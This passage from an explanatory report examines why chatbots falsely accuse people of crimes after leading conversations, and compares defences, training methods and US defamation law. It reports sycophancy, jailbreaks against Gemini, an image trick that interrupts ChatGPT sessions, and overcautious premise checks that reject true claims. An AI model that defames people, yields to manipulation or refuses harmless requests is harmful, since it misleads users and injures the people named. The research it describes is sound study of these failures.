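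One objection to these limits is that they exclude the people who most need protection. Tests with invented names can't measure the risk to a court reporter whose real name appears alongside reports of hundreds of crimes. Researchers should address this by recruiting reporters, lawyers and whistleblowers as volunteers, even though this makes the sample smaller and less random.

Asking a chatbot about public figures without their consent is easier to defend when the question is neutral and the answers stay private, because the test checks a product that millions of people use. Publishing the crimes it invented about them is harder to justify, since readers usually need to know only how often the chatbot made false accusations and how serious they were. If a chatbot keeps accusing the same person, the tester should privately send the name and the full answers to the developer, who can investigate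 the cause.

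## Defences applied while the model answers

An operator whose chatbot makes false accusations after certain conversations can apply defences without retraining the model. Some defences change the model's internal computation as it answers, and others change the prompt or intercept the reply. No known study has tested any of them on false accusations against people. Name blocking is the only one that has been used in real cases, and there is no known measurement of how well it worked.

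| Defence | Who can apply it | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off attention heads | Anyone with the model's weights | General facts, maths problems, medical questions |
| Contrastive decoding | Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities | Questions about celebrities, invented facts |
| Asking again in a new conversation | Any user | No direct test |
| Instructions to ignore earlier text | Any user | Secret words in stories |
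| Checking a question's premises | Developers and some users | Questions about cancer, history and everyday facts |
| Blocking names | The company that runs the chatbot | No controlled test |

### Switching off attention heads

Some attention heads make words from the prompt more likely to appear in the answer, and others make the right answer less likely when the prompt contains irrelevant text. Anyone with access to the model's weights can set these heads' outputs to zero.

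Niu and colleagues did this with the 36 heads they had found for questions about capital cities. In one example, the prompt contained a statement that Moscow is the capital of Germany, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria. The intervention moved "Berlin" from second to 53rd place among the model's predictions and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th. Performance on arithmetic, translation and spelling correction dropped by 3% at most. But each kind of fact involved a different set of heads, so an operator would first have to find the heads that matter for accusations.

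To find heads that would work more generally, Liu and Chu searched separately for each of 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads found in at least eight searches. These made up 2% to 4% of the heads in each of six models. The table shows averages over the six models. Entrainment is the gain per token when a model repeats the earlier sentence.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy after an unhelpful statement |
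|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared across kinds of fact | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Specific to each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Switching off the shared heads nearly halved entrainment but recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy after an unhelpful statement rose from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the 82.8% it achieved on the question alone.

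Kukreja and colleagues used a gentler method. They left the heads on but stopped about ten per model from reading the distracting text. The blocked share of a head's attention then moves to the rest of the prompt. If P is the part of the head's output that comes from the distracting text, U is the rest, and a is the share of attention on the distracting text, the output changes by

−P + (a / (1 − a)) × U

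With a at 0.2, for example, the head loses P and its other output grows by a quarter.

The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, then tested them in four base models on maths problems, questions about Wikipedia passages and questions about medical abstracts. On average, the method restored 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text, ranging from 48.5% on the Wikipedia questions to 63.3% on the medical ones. At the average rate, a model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would return to about 71%. Blocking twenty heads, some of which also read useful evidence, restored only 30.5% of the lost accuracy.

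A second method in the same paper recovered 97.6%, but it needs a clean run, in which the model processes the prompt without the distracting text. At each step of the answer, the researchers copy the list of numbers at the last position in one chosen layer from the clean run into a run that includes the distracting text. An operator who could produce the clean run would already know which text to remove and could use that run's answer. The method is useful for diagnosis because it shows that nearly all of the damage passes through that one point in the model.

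The ten-head method needs no clean run, but someone still has to mark which part of the prompt the heads should not attend to. Marking everything before the question about Dana Reyes would include any genuine court record the user had pasted in. These heads contribute little to the model's use of helpful text, so the record should keep most of its effect, but Kukreja and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations. Their method also works partly by restoring support for the right answer, which it cannot do if the model has learned nothing about Reyes.

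### Contrastive decoding

*Contrastive decoding* runs the model on two versions of the prompt and favours tokens that are more likely with one than with the other. Zhang and colleagues developed a form of it to counter knowledge overshadowing, in which a common pattern displaces a rarer one. Their shortened prompt leaves out the rarer detail, so its predictions show what the common pattern favours by itself. Each candidate token y then gets a score:

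score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | shortened prompt)

For Reyes, the full prompt could be the embezzler chat followed by "Dana Reyes is known for", and the shortened prompt could be the same text without her name. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is calculated as if the two words were the only candidates.

| Next word | Full prompt | Without her name | Score | New probability |
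|---|---|---|---|---|
| "embezzling" | 20% | 25% | −0.22 | 21% |
| "designing" | 15% | 5% | 1.10 | 79% |

Before the subtraction, "embezzling" was more likely than "designing". But "embezzling" was just as likely without Reyes's name, so it came from the chat and not from anything the model knew about her. The subtraction favours "designing" because its probability depended on her name.

The choice of what to remove from the prompt is critical. If the shortened prompt kept her name but dropped the chat, the subtraction would further raise the probability of the words that the chat had already made more likely.

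Subtraction alone would also favour absurd words. A word whose probability rose from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 when the name was added would score 4.6, higher than "designing". Zhang and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that have a fairly high probability given the full prompt. Some tokens, called "escape tokens", are likely with the full prompt but not with the shortened one, and a separate rule drops those with low confidence.

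On questions about celebrities, contrastive decoding reduced the error rate of Mistral-7B from 80.6% to 65.3% and that of Llama-2-13B from 86.1% to 76.4%, so both models still got most answers wrong. Two other approaches did not help Mistral-7B. Its error rate was 80.9% when it was given more instructions and 82.7% when the prompt repeated the neglected detail.

The method can also discard true evidence. Suppose the user has pasted in a genuine record of Reyes's conviction for embezzling, and "embezzling" has a probability of 60% whether or not the final question includes her name. Its score is zero. If adding her name raises "designing" from 4% to 12%, that word scores 1.10 and the method chooses it despite the record. The subtraction penalises whatever the earlier text supports regardless of the name, whether that text is a court record about Reyes or a chat about strangers.

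Contrastive decoding also takes more computation. Scoring takes two runs of the model instead of one. Finding the neglected detail takes many more, because Zhang and colleagues remove the prompt's tokens one at a time and compare the predictions. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens, this would take about 2,000 extra runs.

### Asking again in a new conversation

A user can turn memory off, open a new conversation and ask about Reyes again. This removes every prime in the earlier conversation, including any the user hadn't noticed. No known study has tested this as a defence against false accusations, although the control prompts in priming experiments work in the same way.

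Asking again in the same conversation is a weaker check, because the model's first answer is still in the prompt. Liu and Chu repeated each question with the model's own answer placed before it. Four of their six models did slightly better, but the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%.

The new question has to be neutral, because "When was she charged?" would introduce the false premise that she was charged into any conversation. The user may also need to add back harmless details that identify the right person, such as Reyes's employer or town.

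Asking again in a new conversation is better at exposing false accusations prompted by the earlier chat than those the model learned in training. If a model accuses Reyes in 1.4% of answers after the embezzler chat and in 0.2% without it, an answer in a new conversation will almost certainly not repeat the accusation. But if the model learned a false rumour in training and repeats it in 90% of answers, the new answer will probably repeat it, as happened with the persistent errors that Tran studied. The user may then take the repetition as confirmation.

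An operator could automate the check by running each question about a person a second time without the earlier conversation and withholding any damaging claim that appeared only in the first answer. This would roughly double the cost of those answers. It would also withhold true claims from a document the user supplied, unless the software passed that document to the second run.

### Instructions to ignore earlier text

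Telling the model to disregard the earlier conversation is the easiest defence to apply, but the text about embezzlers stays in the prompt and the model still processes it.

The best evidence on such instructions comes from the secret-word test that Holtzman and West published in May 2026, in which a second model had to match a word to one of two stories and chance was 50%. The researchers varied the instruction to the model that wrote the story:

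- *No secrecy:* the prompt said only "Your word is", followed by the word.
- *Don't reveal:* the model had to avoid mentioning the word or hinting at it.
- *Actively hide:* the model also had to avoid any themes or imagery associated with it.

Without a secrecy instruction, the second model picked the right story at least 97% of the time for four of the five models tested. The instruction "Don't reveal" lowered this rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, where the rate stayed at 78%.

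The instruction to "actively hide" the secret made most models overcorrect. The second model picked the right story only 25% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4, far below chance. The stories avoided the secret so thoroughly that a story about something else seemed a better match. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over 90 miles an hour.

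By analogy, a chatbot that tries hard to avoid the subject of embezzlement might describe Reyes as scrupulously honest, with no more evidence than it had for calling her an embezzler. That claim would harm Reyes less, but an employer might rely on it. The analogy is loose because the secrets were single words, the tasks were creative, and being told to hide a word differs from being told to ignore a conversation.

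The stronger instruction did prevent the most obvious leaks. With up to 20 attempts, the second model named the exact word for 45 of 210 stories under "don't reveal" and 2 of 210 under "actively hide". Similarly, an instruction might stop a chatbot from writing "embezzling" while leaving a suspicious tone in its answer.

Telling models to think about a decoy word also helped. In Holtzman and West's tests, this reduced detection of the real secret to chance for Llama 4. But the second model could then detect the decoy 71% of the time, so the decoy had replaced the secret as an influence.

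### Checking the premises of a question

If a user asks "When was Dana Reyes charged?", a chatbot can first check whether she was charged at all. A typical system lists the question's assumptions, checks each one against the model's memory or documents, and then either answers the question or corrects the user.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested whether such checks also worsen answers to ordinary questions. They used four sets of questions, including some with absurd premises, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on ordinary ones.

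The table shows results for four methods used with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 cancer questions with a false premise and 100 without. No method had access to documents. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the figures are the share of replies that got a 5.

| Method | False premise | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Use a prompt that software tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
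| List the assumptions and check each one | 57% | 63% |
| First ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% |

Whether a check helps overall depends on how common false premises are. If p is the share of questions with a false premise, the overall share of top-scoring answers is

p × (share on false-premise questions) + (1 − p) × (share on ordinary questions)

Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions that people had put to ChatGPT and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, answering directly gives an overall score of about 91% (0.13 × 29% + 0.87 × 100%), while asking first about false assumptions gives about 16% (0.13 × 92% + 0.87 × 5%). On a test set containing only questions with false premises, the same check would appear to raise the score from 29% to 92%.

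The break-even point, where the two results are equal, is p = 60% for this check and only 16% for the tuned prompt. With a sample of 100 questions, the real share could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%, so the tuned prompt might make answers slightly better or slightly worse overall.

Nobody appears to have measured how often questions about a person's supposed crimes contain false premises, and the rate could be far higher or lower than for the average question. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, although endorsing a false charge against Reyes could do much more harm than doubting a true statement. At 13%, asking first about false assumptions would be worthwhile only if failing on a false premise were about ten times as harmful as failing on an ordinary question.

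Most of the over-correction came from the step that judges each assumption. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the assumptions directly, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones about cancer but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It accepted 36 of the true ones with web search, and 25 when it reasoned without documents. On simple facts about people and things, it accepted 74% of the true assumptions from memory and 76% with web search. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

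This is a serious problem for people little has been written about, since a chatbot may deny that Reyes is an architect merely because it can't find information about her. The scoring scale also gives only 3 out of 5 to a reply that says a claim needs further verification, so a method tuned to it might produce firm denials instead of replies such as "I have no record of that".

Documents can also make a check too lenient. When the method that first checks for false assumptions could use web search, it almost stopped flagging them. Its share of top scores rose from 5% to 99% on ordinary questions but fell from 92% to 28% on questions with false premises.

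Wang and colleagues also tried FAITH, which switches off heads linked to errors on false premises. They switched off heads that an earlier study had identified using questions about films. With these heads off, Qwen2.5-7B got the lowest score for 97% of false premises in the cancer questions, compared with 95% when it simply answered.

### Blocking names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media found that it did the same with Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had falsely accused of harassment, and with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. If a user typed one of these names anywhere in a conversation, ChatGPT displayed an error and ended the chat. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

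An Ars Technica report excerpted in the AI Incident Database describes a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before the user could see it. Because such a filter checks only for the name, it works regardless of the earlier conversation, but it blocks true statements as well as false ones.

The filter probably began with Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements after he threatened to sue. The reasons for filtering the other names are less certain. Turley had complained publicly, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that nobody from ChatGPT had contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, and did not know why his name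 was on the list.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. Techdirt suggests that the blocked David Mayer may have been a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant who used the same name. If so, a filter meant to protect one man from being mistaken for someone else also stopped ChatGPT from naming any other David Mayer, including David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. The Independent reported that ChatGPT could later write "David Mayer" again, while the other five names remained blocked.

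The filter also blocked legitimate questions. A student could not ask ChatGPT about Turley's testimony to Congress against impeaching Donald Trump. Pasting in a long article that mentioned Zittrain once would have ended the conversation. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a repost of the Ars Technica report, describes how the engineer Riley Goodside showed that an attacker could deliberately interrupt a session by hiding "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image.

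Willison (2024) noted that the filter applied only to the ChatGPT apps and not to OpenAI's interface for developers, so other companies' software could still produce the false claims. A filter that matches names would also miss an accusation that identified someone only by job and employer.

Techdirt argues that blocking names is a cheap way to avoid legal threats but is not sustainable or scalable. It is also of little use to someone like Reyes, who would first have to learn that a chatbot had accused her in a stranger's conversation and then persuade the company to block her name. Blocking it would also stop the chatbot from telling people true things about her, such as that she is an architect.

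## Defences built in by training

Blocking a name protects one person at a time, but training changes the model's weights, so it could in principle protect people whose names no developer has come across. A developer can train a model to ignore misleading additions to the prompt, to admit ignorance, or to disclose what influenced its answer. No known study has tried any of these methods against false accusations, so everything below about applying them to Dana Reyes is untested.

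### Training for the same answer with and without a prime

*Consistency training* works with pairs of prompts. The *clean* prompt contains only the question, and the *wrapped* prompt adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a user's mistaken opinion. The developer records the model's own answer to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped one. In the standard version, which Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, training minimises the sum, over all wrapped prompts, of

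−log P(clean answer | wrapped prompt)

If the clean answer has a probability of 5% after the addition, this loss is 3.0. At 90%, it is only 0.1.

Training examples for Reyes might look like this:

| Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt | Answer to train on |
|---|---|---|
| "What is Dana Reyes known for?" | The same question after a conversation about embezzlers | "I have no information about Dana Reyes." |
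| "Has Dana Reyes been charged with fraud?" | "You told me earlier that Dana Reyes was charged with fraud. Has she been?" | "I have no record of any charge." |
| "What is Dana Reyes known for?" | The same question after a genuine court record of her conviction | An answer based on the record |

In the last row, the right answer differs from the answer to the clean prompt, so this pair is not an example of consistency training. A developer would have to keep such pairs out of the standard procedure, or the model would learn to ignore court records.

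Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the method at Google DeepMind on four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For training, they took multiple-choice questions from public tests and added a user's preference for a wrong option, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They then measured how often each model chose the user's wrong option on MMLU, a different test covering many academic subjects. The training reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on the unaltered questions, and the two largest Gemma models became slightly more accurate.

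The training answers have to come from the model itself. When the researchers used answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, every model did worse, except that the smallest tied on sycophancy.

They also tried matching the model's internal numbers rather than its words. This version minimises the average squared difference between the numbers for the wrapped prompt and those the original model computed for the clean one. It compares only the numbers for the text that both prompts share at the end, which for Reyes would be the question. Training raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 64%. Overwriting the numbers with the clean ones achieved 86%, but this is possible only when the clean prompt is available.

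The side effects were clearer in a second experiment, on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The version trained on internal numbers answered 88.3% of them, though it stopped far fewer jailbreaks. By analogy, a chatbot trained heavily to avoid making accusations might refuse to discuss a politician's real conviction.

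### Consistency is only as good as the clean answer

If a model already answers a neutral question by saying that Reyes embezzled money, consistency training will teach it to say so whatever conversation came before. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem in the jailbreak experiment by keeping only prompts that the model answered safely when the jailbreak text was absent.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani deliberately gave models particular kinds of bad behaviour, then applied consistency training. The training suppressed some faults but made sycophantic models more sycophantic. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and checking for problems again afterwards.

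A model can also be consistent in an unhelpful way. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewarded models for treating paired political requests alike. Models hedged and refused more when the reward covered only tone, and went along with whatever position the request took when it covered only helpfulness. Combining the two rewards prevented both problems. Rewarding a chatbot for treating Reyes and her neighbour equally could likewise teach it to say nothing about either.

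### Training on the model's own mistakes

Standard consistency training shows the model good answers but never the bad ones it would have written. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model answer the wrapped prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it had followed the clean prompt. The training reduces

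log P(token | wrapped prompt, current model) − log P(token | clean prompt, original model)

Suppose the current model gives "embezzling" a probability of 20% after the embezzler chat, while the original gives it 0.1% after the question alone. The difference in log probability is log 200, or about 5.3, so training strongly reduces the word's probability. A word equally likely in both cases contributes nothing.

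Across three open models, the new method cut the rate at which the model gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the standard method cut it to 11.2%. The standard method also caused some large losses of ability, including a drop of 28 percentage points on a mathematics test. The new method largely avoided these losses. The training and test questions were different, but both added a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, which is very different from adding a long conversation that never mentions Reyes.

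### What consistency training teaches a model to ignore

Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared four versions of consistency training on the same data in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). One version matched the model's answers, another its internal numbers, a third its attention patterns, and the fourth how often it chose the suggested option. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions, always placing the hint before the question.

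All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint of the kind used in training, but also less likely to follow a correct one, by about as much. The researchers tried to fix this by correcting the training answer whenever the hint was right, but the models still didn't learn to tell right hints from wrong ones.

These hints were suggestions such as "I believe the answer is B", with no evidence behind them. A court record is evidence, and a trained model might still give it proper weight. But earlier evaluations of these methods used only wrong hints, so they could not have detected a model giving such evidence too little weight.

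The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. Every version removed at least 80% of the hint's influence on the test questions when the hint came first, as in training, but the versions that matched internal numbers or attention removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. This is mildly encouraging for the embezzler chat, which comes before the question, but less so when a user adds "I heard she was charged" at the end. Training with hints in several positions improved protection against hints at the end of the prompt, though in Llama it halved protection against hints at the beginning.

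Protection was weaker against unfamiliar kinds of hint, such as a distracting argument or a planted earlier answer. In Llama, the version that matched answers barely reduced these hints' influence.

The training did not remove the mechanism by which a hint affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset a small group of attention heads to the values they have without the hint, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. If accusations work through the same mechanism, a strong enough prime might still affect the answer.

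### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, which training can also counter. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used three scores: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer.

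If p is the chance that a guess is right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Guessing therefore pays only if p is above one half. If "I don't know" also scored −1, guessing would never be worse.

Training adjusts each answer's score relative to its group by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. In a group with one admission of ignorance and one wrong answer, three-way scoring gives the admission an adjusted score of +1 and the wrong answer −1. Two-way scoring gives both an adjusted score of zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

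The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B without search, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last column is what remains after the other two.

| Training | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Imitating "I don't know" on questions the model kept failing | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| Two-way scores | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
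| Three-way scores | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

The three-way scores cut wrong answers by more than half and correct answers by about one percentage point. About two in five of the answers the model attempted were still wrong.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar pattern on questions about people and other entities. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore still answered about 27% of all questions incorrectly.

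A developer could set a higher penalty for false accusations. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 9 would require 90% confidence. Nobody appears to have tried this with claims about people, and it could make a model decline too often. According to *KARL* (2026), even fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1 can lead a model to decline so often early in training that it never recovers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

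### When a prime makes a name seem familiar

A model trained this way declines to answer when its confidence is low. If earlier conversation raises that confidence without adding evidence, the model may answer anyway. The training doesn't obviously protect against this, because the training questions don't follow misleading conversation.

Whether a model declines questions about little-known people could depend heavily on an internal signal of familiarity. In an experiment reported in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4-12B declined 81% of questions about real but little-known athletes. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the model declined none of these questions, and none about invented athletes. The experiment doesn't show that a conversation can strengthen the signal as much. Che and Li's work on an older Gemma model is a reason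 for caution, because a change within the natural range had almost no effect in that model.

Ordinary text can also make models less likely to admit that they don't know something. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to the game *Minecraft* after the models' training and after the date of the documents they could search. One question described riding across the plains and jumping a fence, then asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The model could find plenty of information on horses and other armour but nothing about copper horse armour. Removing the familiar scenario made all ten models tested in this way more likely to admit that they didn't know. The embezzler chat might have a similar effect because it surrounds an unknown name with a subject the model can discuss at length.

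Letting a model decline to answer may not be enough if the prompt has misled it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, found that adding an option to abstain tended to lower performance, most of all when the prompt contained misleading text. The researchers concluded that the models were not just unsure.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that questions with false assumptions were also difficult, even for leading models of the time, and that larger models were no better at abstaining. A direct test would take a model trained to abstain and ask it about Reyes with no earlier conversation, after the embezzler chat, and after a harmless conversation that mentions her name many times.

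### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

A chatbot could at least warn the user when its answer depended on something in the conversation. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether models do this. They gave each model a question together with a suggested answer, then asked it the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as *influential* if the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the four repeats. If the model also gave that answer in at least three of the repeats, they counted the suggestion as making no difference.

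Nine of eleven leading models disclosed an influential suggestion in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited suggestions in 65% of the cases where they had made no difference.

The researchers then trained four open models with a method called CREDIT. They kept each model's reasoning and answer and rewrote only the final line, which lists what the answer relied on. This is *counterfactual training*, because the correct line depends on what the model would have answered without the suggestion. The table shows results before and after training.

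| Model | Influence not disclosed | Credit given without influence | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 59% → 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 67% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 23% → 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 40% → 40% |

The last column shows that the models became much better at reporting that a suggestion had changed their answer, but wrong suggestions still misled them about as often as before. A chatbot trained this way might still write that Reyes was convicted of fraud, and only add a note that it had relied on the user's remark.

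A note can also mislead users when it is true. If a chatbot accuses Reyes because of a false rumour it learned in training, the correct line is "none", since nothing in the conversation changed the answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of information. Training on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and another AI's answers also improved disclosure of claimed expertise, but it barely helped with notes in the *system prompt*, the operator's hidden instructions. Training on user suggestions alone made disclosure of tool results worse. The embezzler chat differs even more from the training cases, because the method requires information that points to a particular answer, and nothing in the chat points to a particular answer about Reyes.

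### Warmer models and factual errors

Some training makes a model easier to mislead. Instruction tuning may increase semantic leakage, as Gonen and colleagues found, and training for a friendlier tone may reduce accuracy.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment on five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. The models were trained on 1,617 real chatbot conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

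To check whether warmth was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the original models or better. Warm training mostly did not lower scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on conversations from the same source with unaltered replies, and found losses at least as large as those from warm replies. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost 9 percentage points on a test of common misconceptions with either kind of reply. They attribute the losses to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

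The two controls may conflict because GPT-4o rewrote the cold replies, while the unaltered replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and training a newer model on old replies can make it worse. Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth may have some effect. When they trained on examples closer to the tests, all three models did worse on MASK with a warm tone throughout than with a tone suited to each task. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

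Neither study included accusations. If the results carry over, a warm chatbot would be more likely to agree with a distressed user who wrongly believes that Reyes committed fraud.

### How one trained fact can spread

A developer can also introduce an error while teaching a model something new. In an early study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues at Google DeepMind inserted invented facts into the training of PaLM-8B, a 2022 model. One was that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The model then used "79" for mammals' running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content.

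The researchers called this priming, but it came from the weights, not the prompt, so a new conversation would not remove it. Facts that contradicted common knowledge spread more than mundane facts or jumbled text, and lasted for more than 10,000 training steps. Discarding the smallest 85% or so of the weight changes every 500 steps nearly erased the invented facts, with little harm to the rest of the training. The study used only five invented facts.

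Later work found wider damage from training on new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones, but stayed stable when the training contained only known facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used biographies and found that learning new facts changed how much attention a model gave to people's names. The resulting errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording.

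A company might train a chatbot on internal files that include a report about one employee's theft. If the effect extends to such material, the chatbot could mention theft when asked about colleagues whose files use the same phrases. Nobody has tested this, but a company could avoid the risk by letting the chatbot search the files instead of training it on them.

### Choosing between the methods

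| Training | What it needs | Unfamiliar primes | Legitimate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Prompt pairs and sound clean answers | Weaker protection, which varies with position | Correct hints lose about as much influence as wrong ones |
| Abstention | Questions with known answers | No direct test | With search results, accuracy rose from 38% to 44% in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 39% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B |
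| Disclosure | Several answers to each question, with and without the added information | Partial improvement | Answers stay much the same |

Abstention training looks the most useful for someone like Reyes, because the correct answer about her is usually that the model doesn't know. Consistency training is better suited to keeping the model from changing that answer once it gives it. A developer could combine the two, but would need some examples in which the earlier text is genuine evidence and some in which it isn't. Gupta and colleagues cite one promising precedent, a study that used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time. The models in that study kept their performance when the hint was right.

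The training examples should use invented names. Some versions of consistency training teach the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer, including the misleading text added to the prompt. If that text accuses real people, the model could learn the accusations it is supposed to ignore. A developer can reduce that risk by training only on the answers.

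## Who is legally responsible when the prompt was leading

Training can make false accusations less likely but can't prevent every one. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that Dana Reyes embezzled money, Reyes could blame the company that runs the chatbot, the user who asked, or both. No known judgment concerns a conversation like the embezzler chat, in which nobody mentions Reyes until the last question. The court cases so far have involved a request for a summary, questions that assumed guilt, and short web searches.

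### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation in the United States is mainly state law, and the details vary by state. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's memorandum *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) lists four elements of a defamation claim. The right-hand column below is largely inference, because courts have said little about leading prompts.

| Element | What Reyes would have to show | How a leading prompt could matter |
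|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | A reasonable reader would take the answer as a factual claim about her | A user who was trying to provoke a mistake has reason to doubt the answer |
| Publication | Someone other than Reyes received the answer | If she typed the question herself, perhaps nobody else saw the answer |
| Fault | The company was at least careless | A contrived prompt is harder to foresee than an ordinary question |
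| Harm | The answer injured her, usually by damaging her reputation | A user who provoked the answer may think no less of her |

The standard of fault depends on who the claimant is. A private person like Reyes usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite.

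A company could use few of the arguments in the right-hand column for the embezzler chat. The user typed nothing false about Reyes, was not trying to provoke an error, and had no particular reason to doubt the answer. The company could still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this accusation.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation had brought the suit in Washington State, and it had nothing to do with the radio host Mark Walters, according to Bar & Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. But ChatGPT said the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds.

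Riehl had asked only for a summary of a legal complaint. The model could not read the document, but a complaint always accuses somebody of something, so any summary it made up would need a defendant and an offence. That may have contributed to the error, though nobody has tested it.

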